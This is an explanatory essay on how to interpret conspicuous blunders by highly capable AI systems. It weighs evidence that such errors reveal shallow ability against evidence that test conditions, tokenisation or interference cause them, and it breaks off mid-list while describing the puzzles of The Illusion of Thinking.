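# How to interpret conspicuous blunders in highly capable AI systems

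## What a conspicuous blunder is and what can cause one

AI systems that outdo experts at difficult tasks also make errors that most people would avoid. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood open since 1859, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). In the same month Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, published a question that several leading models get wrong: how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them? (Four.)

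A conspicuous blunder, such as miscounting the mugs, is an error that looks elementary to people but is made by a system that does well on tasks they find much harder. A pocket calculator's inability to count mugs is not a blunder, because nobody expects a calculator to see. The error only has to look elementary; some moves by Go programs struck professional commentators as mistakes but turned out to be excellent. Kelly and colleagues picked their questions by a similar standard, requiring each to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and startling when a leading model failed it. People disagree about why such errors happen, and the definition does not settle the question.

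The wider pattern got its name from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues about a field experiment on knowledge workers using AI. The frontier is the border between the tasks a system can do and the tasks it can't. If it followed human difficulty, the easy tasks would be inside and the hard ones outside. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argued that it is jagged, so that of two tasks that seem equally hard to a person, the system can do one and not the other. Most writers now shorten the phrase to "jagged frontier", and jagged capability means a profile of strengths and weaknesses that does not follow the human order of difficulty. A jagged profile makes conspicuous blunders likely, but not every apparent blunder is a sign of one, since a misprint in the answer key can make a correct answer look wrong.

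### Competence, performance and capability

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker actually says, including false starts and slips caused by distraction or lapses of memory. A professor who loses the thread halfway through a long sentence still knows English grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Machines that come close to human accuracy still fail in ways that no person would, and Firestone asks when such a failure reflects a deep difference in underlying capacity and when it is only superficial.

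An AI system's competence is what it can do under suitable conditions, and its performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Performance can fall short of competence, but it can also make a system look more competent than it is, for example when the training text included an exam question and its answer.

"Able to do" still needs a definition. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed in 2024 that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. As Burden (2024) summarises the idea in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, a model is trying if its output is best described as aiming at the task. So a refusal to answer the mug question is no evidence about whether the model can count. The definition is harder to apply when a model is given a famous riddle with one crucial detail changed and gives the textbook answer to the original. It doesn't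 clearly settle whether the model tried the altered riddle and failed or succeeded at a different riddle. "Reliably" also requires a threshold, which depends on the use. A system that counts correctly nineteen times in twenty is good enough for tallying guests at a party but not for dispensing pills.

Burden distinguishes more precisely between a single response and an ability. A task, such as solving mazes, is a set of instances μ, the individual mazes. A system π gives a response R(π, μ) to each instance. Because the response can vary from run to run, Burden uses its expected value, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)], which for mazes is the success rate over many tries at the same maze. In these terms, a blunder is one draw of R on one μ. A capability claim is about how ψ behaves over the whole range of instances, for example the size of the largest maze that the system can reliably solve.

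Inferring a system's capability from the draw requires a theory of which instances are difficult. There is a good one for human chess players, because a single rating predicts most results, and someone who beats the world champion will almost never lose to an amateur. Burden asks whether a chess computer that could beat the champion and also lose to an amateur would be good at chess. The question has no obvious answer because the usual theory of difficulty no longer works, and a conspicuous blunder raises the suspicion that the theory has failed in this way.

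### Six causes

At least six different things can lie behind an error that fits the definition:

- The test is faulty. Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 of the 251 groups of questions that had passed their check for human ease, because of ambiguities, wrong reference answers and similar defects.
- The elicitation is poor, elicitation being the prompts, tools, time and training that an evaluator uses to bring out what a system can do. For example, a cap on output length stops a model in the middle of a calculation, and the grader marks the missing answer as wrong.
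- People misunderstand the objective. A Go program that is well ahead gives away points, because its training rewarded winning and the margin counted for nothing.
- The system makes a random slip. A language model gets a sum right nine times and wrong the tenth, with nothing changed in between.
- The system has a systematic gap. A Go program that beats champions misjudges groups of stones that close into a ring, and does so game after game.
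- The ability is missing. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of careful looking on which people averaged 96.1%, the since superseded GPT-5.5 failed every item in 11 of the 17 tasks.

A faulty test and poor elicitation are auxiliary factors, meaning causes of failure that are not part of the ability under test. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf count neglecting such factors as a human-centred bias. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists several background conditions of a test, including whether the evaluator reaches the model directly or through a consumer assistant, the setting that controls randomness, the tools available, and the limits on text or queries. It also recommends that evaluators record the model's exact name and version and whether anyone has fine-tuned it, but a screenshot on social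 media usually includes none of these conditions or details.

Whether a failure counts as a systematic gap or a missing ability depends on how narrowly one defines abilities. If a model can count scattered coins but not overlapping keys, one could say either that it has a gap in its counting or that it lacks the ability to count overlapping objects. The label matters less than the extent of the failure, because a user who knows where a gap ends can still rely on the system elsewhere. Some gaps are also exploitable, meaning that someone can trigger them on purpose, and an unlucky input may trigger them by chance.

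Several of the six causes can apply at once. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests visual perception with 2,876 items. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models had failed 461 of the items (16%) in all three runs. Occasional slips can hardly explain 24 failures in 24 attempts at an item. A gap that the models share, an ability that they all lack or an error in the answer key could, and the 461 items may well include some of each. A single error can also have several causes. For example, a model may have a weak spot for mugs half hidden behind others and count them correctly only half the time, when more time to reason might have raised that to nearly always. The weak spot, chance and too little time to reason would then all help explain a wrong count.

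### How the systems produce their outputs

Go programs in the line of AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combine two neural networks with a tree search. The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability, in effect a shortlist of moves worth considering. The value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it. The search uses both networks to look ahead. It starts at the current position and follows a line of moves, favoring moves that the policy network rates highly, that have led to good estimates so far, or that it has hardly tried. When it reaches a new position, it gets an estimate from the value network, averages that estimate into every position it passed through, and starts again from the current position. The number of positions it examines is its number of visits. When the visits run out, the program normally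 plays the move it has visited most.

Each part can cause an elementary-looking error. If the policy network gives the opponent's best reply a tiny probability, the search may never examine that reply. If the value network misjudges a whole type of position, looking further ahead mostly repeats the misjudgement until the search reaches positions where the damage is obvious. With too few visits, the search can stop just short of the move that refutes its plan. Older-style chess engines share this last weakness, although they search continuations more exhaustively and their users measure the search by depth, the number of moves ahead.

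Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Because of that randomness, the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Dividing text into tokens also causes errors. A model that receives "strawberry" as two or three tokens does not get the letters one by one, which helps explain why very capable models were, for a while, notorious for miscounting the r's in the word.

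Reasoning effort is how much intermediate text a language model may produce before it answers. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it compute more. The steps also hold partial results for later use. At the lowest settings, the model has to answer almost immediately, so it can blunder as a person would if they had to multiply two four-digit numbers aloud without pausing.

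"The AI" often refers to more than the network. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and processes its answers. A harness that silently drops half of a document will make a competent model look as if it cannot read.

### How much one error shows

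With six candidate causes, it is not enough that an error fits one of them, since it may fit the others just as well. The sensible rule is comparative: an error supports one explanation over another only as far as the first made that error more likely. For two explanations A and B and an error E, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds between A and B before the error, and the left-hand side is the odds after it. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, is all that the error contributes.

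Suppose a model miscounts the mugs in a picture. Explanation A is that it lacks the ability and gets 90% of such pictures wrong. Explanation B is that it has the ability and slips on 5% of them. The model has done well on similar pictures before, so B started out twenty times as likely as A. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which moves the odds of A to B from 1 : 20 to 18 : 20, or nearly even. Suppose the model then gets the same question in a fresh conversation, and the two tries are independent. A second wrong answer multiplies the odds by 18 again, making them about 16 to 1 in favor of A. A right answer multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.95, making them more than 10 to 1 in favor of B. People who post blunders seldom ask a second time, though it takes only a minute.

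Rerunning the question will hardly distinguish a wrong answer key from a missing ability. If the key is wrong, a grader will fail the model's correct count nearly every time, much as it would if the model could not count. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, but checking the key against the picture will separate them.

E should also include how the error was found. If a system slips 5% of the time, an error in a single try is unlikely, but the chance of at least one error in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the system lacks the ability, at least one error is almost certain, so the ratio of the two probabilities is barely above 1. Someone who sees only the one bad answer that a user picked out of a hundred conversations has therefore learned almost nothing about which explanation is right, however absurd the answer looks.

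By the same arithmetic, a success can be much stronger evidence than a failure. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that several independent checking programs had accepted the proof a day later. If Alpöge and Claude together had lacked the ability to do the mathematics, the chance of that outcome would have been practically zero, so the likelihood ratio is enormous. It doesn't settle how to divide the credit between them. The ratio also compares only explanations of a mathematical result, so the proof is evidence about whether Claude can count mugs only to the extent that the two abilities go together in machines.

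## The case that elementary errors reveal shallow ability

A single wrong answer picked out of a hundred conversations is weak evidence, so the serious version of this case uses pairs of questions. The first is a problem the model solves, and the second changes something that doesn't affect the method, such as a name, a number or the wording. Someone who understands why the method works will solve both. If the model solves only the original, its first answer must have depended on details that are irrelevant to the principle, and that success is weaker evidence of ability than it seemed.

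A model will probably solve the original question whether it has learned the principle or merely absorbed many similar problems. The altered version can distinguish these explanations, because a model that has learned the principle should almost never fail it, while one that hasn't is quite likely to. A high score on a hard exam doesn't rebut this argument, because the training text also contains problems very similar to hard exam questions.

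The argument is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and objected that nothing about a neural network guaranteed this ability. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the reasoning of language models is "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching", and several of the same Apple researchers took up the theme again in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues report "severe generic deficits in generalization and reasoning".

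### Trivial changes to easy questions

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that developers long used to compare models. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates with slots for names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Most scored somewhat lower than on the originals. Google's small Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79%, while OpenAI's far stronger GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, but even changing the names moved scores by an amount that, they wrote, "would not be expected from a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding".

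Adding a clause that sounds relevant and isn't did far more damage. In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88, and a small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the total is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

In one word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The correct total is 190, because size doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini correctly calculated that Oliver picked 88 on Sunday, but then wrote that it needed to subtract the five small ones, and gave a total of 185. Meta's much weaker Llama3-8B made the same mistake. Both models did the arithmetic correctly but treated an irrelevant detail as a reason to subtract.

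GPT-4o scored only 63% on questions with a stray clause like this. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell from 81% to 18%, and o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, fell from 93% to 77%. It mostly didn't help to put eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the stray clause, in the prompt.

The result for changed numbers has not held up well. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a drop of a few points may be due to chance. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not statistically significant under the assumptions Desi Ivanova and colleagues defended in 2025. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in only 8. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals,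 and adjusting for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8. One of the 8, Phi-2, no longer did worse on the new questions once it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so its drop was probably due to arithmetic errors. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than reliance on familiar patterns.

None of this applies to the results for the irrelevant clause. GPT-4o's 32-point drop is far too large to be noise, and Długosz and colleagues, who studied only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, did not examine that part of the study.

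By 2026 leading models did well on a similar test. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the worked steps leading to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still got 98% to 100% right when steps were missing or superfluous ones were added, while superfluous steps lowered the accuracy of the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini by 4 points. The evidence is indirect, because a redundant step is less likely to mislead a model than the detail about five small kiwis, but a 32-point drop would be surprising in models this steady.

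The sensitivity remains on other material. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests reasoning models (those that developers train to work at length before answering) on puzzles that ask whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Shuffling the list can't change the correct answer, but it changed the models' performance on every type of puzzle, improving it on one type.

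Nezhurina and colleagues asked an even simpler question: if Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 almost never got this version right, but it almost always succeeded when Alice had 1 sister and 4 brothers. Averaged over four such versions and three styles of prompt, GPT-4o was correct 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most models stayed below 20%. The usual wrong answer left Alice out, and models often explained it confidently.

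The control questions make this result hard to dismiss. When asked how many girls there are in total, which requires the same sum, most models were right nearly every time. So they could add and could count Alice as a girl, but they failed to count her as one of her brother's sisters.

Reasoning models fixed only some of these failures. o1-preview scored close to 100% on a harder question about Alice's cousins, on which o1-mini scored close to zero. But on a question about circles of colleagues, o1-preview's score ranged from under 60% to over 80% when a single number in the question changed. The phrase "complete reasoning breakdown" in the paper's title was therefore too strong within months, although scores still fluctuated. A newer model's success on the original question would prove little, because the question has been public since 2024. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that some of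 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's better scores were already due to such questions appearing in its training data.

### What the models might be relying on

"Pattern matching" explains little unless we specify which patterns and use them to predict the failures. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) does this. It argues that because developers train language models to predict the next word of Internet text, accuracy should depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text and, more weakly, how probable the input is. This should hold even when a fixed procedure determines the answer, making probability irrelevant to the task.

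A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 12 takes the same procedure as undoing a shift of 13, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more probable. It decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

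This reading has survived better than any other from the period, although the effect has shrunk. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers down to 47% for the least probable. It did almost as well on most rare versions of tasks as on the common ones, forming acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time and from the first letters 100% of the time. The gap returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with *i*, where it did worse in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. o1-preview also produced more intermediate text when the answer was improbable. On ciphers and acronyms, it produced far more for the rare version of the task than for the common one, even where its accuracy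 on the two was nearly identical. A stronger model could score near 100% on all these tasks and still have the same bias, which would then show only on harder ones.

Next-word prediction also lies behind the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never did so, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Paraphrases, larger models and more data did not help.

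The same asymmetry seemed to affect facts about real people. GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify Tom Cruise as her son. Overall, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues counted one correct answer in ten tries as a pass.

Models have no trouble inferring "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. They can therefore make the deduction, even though this failure looks like a perfect example of missing the principle that if A is B, then B is A. Their problem is that they can't look up the stored fact starting from B. People have a mild form of the same problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

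Later work supports this reading by showing that the curse depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy in the reverse direction for GLM, a model with a different training objective, compared with 0% for Llama. A modified training procedure raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports far better results on reversal tasks from models trained on text in both directions, with names kept intact. The curse was real, but it reflects how some models store what they read and is poor evidence that they cannot reason. Trying the Tom Cruise question on a current model would not be a useful test, because the example became famous and the reversed sentence is now probably in the training text.

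### Right answers from unintended rules

A failure under trivial changes reveals a shallow method only indirectly. One can also ask the model for its method, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each puzzle showed a few coloured grids before and after some transformation, and the model had to transform a new grid in the same way and state the rule in words.

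When o3 received the grids as arrays of digits that stood for colours and could run Python code, it solved 75.6% of the puzzles. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or fitted the examples through a feature the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids.

One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them by size and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours, so renumbering them would break the rule without changing the puzzle. In this case, a correct answer is enough to show which trivial change would make the method fail. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models overfit to the usual digits in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two well-known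 benchmarks of the same kind.

When the models received the grids as pictures, accuracy instead understated their understanding. o3 produced a correct grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini produced a correct grid for 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged a grid's size or made other mistakes, so they could not carry out a transformation they had described correctly. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have credited o3 with too much understanding in text and too little in pictures.

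The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer, although Beger and colleagues found that rule and grid matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. The comparison with people is less exact, because for about 19% of people's correct answers the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, and nobody has tested whether people would also take shortcuts if they had to work from digits.

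It also matters whether the intended rule is a standard for competence or for resemblance to humans. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level performance, which matches people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which also resembles people's pattern of judgements and errors. A system that used an unusual rule that works on every version of a puzzle would be fully competent at the puzzle, even though a human would solve it differently. Claude's rule for the middle colour is poor because it would fail on a renumbered row, and it would be equally poor if a human used it.

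### No general ability, or one applied unreliably

"Shallow" can mean that a model has no general method and succeeds only on questions that resemble something it has stored, or that it has a general method but does not apply it every time. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models of 2024 were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". Nezhurina and colleagues have data that look rather similar, but they "do not conclude entire absence of reasoning", because the larger models' correct answers mostly came with correct reasoning.

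Failure under a trivial change is strong evidence against a general method only if whoever has such a method reliably uses it, and people often don't. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked primary-school pupils something like, "There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship. How old is the captain?" Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age, because they had learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. This is close to the kiwi mistake, and it would be odd to conclude from it that the children had no general ability to add.

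Looking inside a model helps tell the two meanings apart. Qu and Gomes (2026) did this with Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They copied internal activity from a run on one word problem into a run on another and measured how the output changed. From this and other measurements, they identified four stages in successive layers. The model first strips away the story, then plans which operations to perform, fills in the numbers and computes the result.

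An irrelevant clause corrupts the planning stage through a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When Qu and Gomes amplified the heads that counteract the wrong plan, the model recovered about half of the answers it had lost. Its accuracy collapsed on problems it normally solves when they disabled heads from the same set.

That favours the view that the model has a general method that sometimes goes wrong, since amplifying a few components can hardly supply a method that the rest of the network lacks. A critic may reply that understanding ought to show in planning, and that choosing a plan because it resembles earlier plans is still pattern matching. Perhaps it is, but this kind of matching already carries over to new stories and new numbers, which is much of what the original argument said was missing. The puzzle experiments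 also support this view. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the rule it gave fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a model that uses a shortcut on one run may well find the intended rule on the next.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is much stronger evidence against the claim that language models have no general ability. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to achieve a novel goal. The goal here was novel, since there was no earlier proof to match, and a computer has checked the steps. Alpöge deserves part of the credit, but he did not dictate the 17 million lines of Lean. At least for mathematics, the proof refutes the claim about language models in general, though the claim could still be true of a particular model such as Phi-3-mini.

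Mirzadeh and colleagues do allow that models can match "more abstract reasoning steps". Broadening "pattern matching" to include a new proof of a famous conjecture would save the claim, but the claim would then no longer predict that a model will be misled by five small kiwis. McCoy and colleagues' theory is more useful here because it specifies which answers will suffer and does not require that the model be unable to reason.

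The proof is compatible with a general ability that a model applies unreliably, because a proof checker filters out invalid attempts. Even if only 1 attempt in 20 at some lemma is valid, a hundred independent attempts will almost certainly include a valid one, and the checker keeps the rest out of the published result. Somebody who asks about Oliver's kiwis usually gets one attempt and no checker. The proof is therefore consistent with leading models still failing easy questions from *Humanity's First Exam* that same month. A company that wants to know how often a model will misread an invoice has to test it on invoices.

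## The case that the test or its conditions cause the error

Developmental psychologists often study subjects who know more than they can show. Infants stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating one surprised them, which suggests they know that unsupported objects fall. They still drop their toys without seeming to care what happens next, probably because they have poor motor control. Firestone uses this example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to argue for "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines, in which neither side fails because of a limitation unrelated to the ability being tested.

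Giving the machine a human limitation can make a comparison fairer. Someone can alter a photograph of an orange so slightly that people see no difference, and an image classifier will call it a power drill. This may happen because a classifier reads every pixel exactly while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes, rather than because machines process images in an alien way, as many researchers thought. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for alterations that still fooled them. The alterations that made these classifiers mistake a cat for a dog also made it look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

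Researchers can also test people under the same limitation as a machine. Some classifiers confidently label a pattern of grey bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". This seems less absurd given that they have to pick from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "grey bars and swirls". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the machine more often than chance.

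A fair comparison between people and neural networks sometimes needs different test materials for each. Ullman and colleagues found that people recognise a small patch of a picture almost perfectly until it shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy suddenly drops. The networks' accuracy declined gradually, which looked like a fundamental difference, but the patches had been chosen through experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues used patches selected for the networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

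### Two biases and three kinds of obstacle

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the argument to language models and describe two biases. Auxiliary oversight is overlooking that a model may have failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a method because people don't use it, even though it works. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers readily question whether a good score reflects competence, but seldom consider that a competent model might score badly.

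Rejecting a model's method is not always chauvinism. An earlier version of the paper, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), contrasts a giant table of memorised sums, which is useless for any sum it doesn't contain, with a general procedure for addition that no human uses. Only the general procedure amounts to competence. By that standard, it is fair to reject Claude's rule for finding the middle colour in a grid puzzle, because the rule depended on arbitrary labels.

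Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor. One is the auxiliary task demand, an extra task that the test adds to the one of interest. To find out whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", an evaluator can show it both sentences and ask for a 1 or a 2, or can skip the question and check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, and a model can follow a grammatical rule without being able to judge sentences by it.

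A computational bottleneck limits how much work a model can put into the task itself. Geiping and colleagues built a model that repeats its internal processing as many times as the user chooses before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks into jars and had to buy larger jars because the (blank) were too big. Without any retraining or change to the sentence, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

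Ordinary reasoning models are limited mostly in how much intermediate text they can write. According to *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning effort as with none, although 35% of requests at the highest setting timed out or hit a technical error before returning an answer. The benchmark sensibly records these requests separately from wrong answers, since a failed connection doesn't show whether the model could have solved the puzzle.

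Mechanistic interference occurs when a network has a mechanism that solves the problem but another process disrupts it. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised answers and then developed a general procedure. The memorised answers interfered with that procedure, so the network did badly on new sums until further training removed them. The wrong plans that Qu and Gomes traced to a few attention heads appear to be the same kind of interference in a much larger network.

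This interpretation may be too charitable, since interference might just mean that the competence is fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the competent mechanism exists and that researchers can isolate it from whatever disrupts it. That is a good answer if we want to know what the network has learned. But it won't reassure someone who depends on the output, because a general procedure that another process regularly overrides is no more useful to them than a missing one.

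### Nested grammar and scrambled alphabets

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" belongs to "man" and "are" belongs to "keys". Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested language models on such sentences in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). The models made almost no errors when the inner noun and its verb were close together, but scored below chance when three words, such as "near the cabinet", were added between them. Millière's survey, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), lists GPT-2-XL among the models that showed this drop. A model that knew nothing about the construction would be right about half the time, so something in the longer sentences must have biased the models towards the wrong form. People did better, and seemed to have a competence for nesting that the models lacked.

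Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given the sentences without any context. When he put a few examples in the prompt, Millière and Rathkopf report, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people. The examples might have taught the models the construction instead of just showing them what the task was, but the people's training, which was longer, might have done the same.

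Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may not have scored above chance on the hardest sentences at first. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human competence.

The dispute over letter-string analogies is harder to settle. In one such problem, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on new analogy problems, including this kind. Lewis and Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt. In an alphabet that begins G, K, D, B, R, GKD would become GKR. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell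 concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also test counting. A model has seen so many sequences in the ordinary alphabet that it can produce the letter two places after O without counting. In a scrambled alphabet, it has to find the starting letter in the list and count forward, which language models did badly. Webb and colleagues presented evidence that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code coped with the new alphabets. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can run a finger along the list.

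The reply is plausible and testable. If counting is the obstacle, models should do much better on scrambled problems that need only the next letter, and they should fail to find the letter two places along even when there is no analogy to solve. If models passed the counting questions and still failed the analogies, Lewis and Mitchell would be right. The success with code supports Webb and colleagues, but code may remove other obstacles besides counting, because the model only has to work out the rule and the computer then applies it without error.

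### Letters and decimals

When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", models often answered two. The error is easier to understand if we look at how the system processes the word.

A tokenizer splits text into pieces before the network processes it. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". It replaces each piece with an identification number, and the network looks up a long list of values for that number. The list doesn't spell out the letters. Similarly, a person who sees the digit 7 and is asked how many e's are in its name has to remember how to spell "seven", because the digit doesn't show the letters.

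The model can learn how its tokens are spelled, because the training text includes dictionaries, misspellings and spelled-out words. But to count the r's in "strawberry", it has to recall that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and then add them up. If it answers immediately, it has to do all this within a fixed amount of computation before the answer. Writing "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" first makes the task easier, because each letter then usually gets its own token and the model can go through them one by one.

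Tokenisation explains why the task is harder for a model than for a child, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues found in 2024 that models could generally recognise which letters a word contained. They mostly made mistakes when a letter occurred more than once, so counting was itself a difficulty.

Many models of the same period also gave 9.11 as larger than 9.8. Tokenisation is again a possible cause, since a model that receives "11" and "8" as separate tokens may compare them as whole numbers. In 2024, the research organisation Transluce examined one such model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using Monitor, its tool that describes each neuron by what activates it and estimates which neurons influenced a given answer. Some of the active neurons related to the September 11 attacks, and others to dates and verses of the Bible, where verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

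Transluce then set the activity of neurons linked to Bible verses, and of related neurons, to zero, and the model answered that 9.8 is larger. This is a clear case of interference, because switching off neurons can't add the ability to compare decimals. The model already had that ability, and something else was overriding it. The evidence would be weaker if switching off an equal number of unrelated neurons also worked, and the result doesn't show that the same neurons cause the error in other models.

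### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The biggest argument about test conditions began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise step by step without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
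- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers that stand in a row with one empty space between them. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

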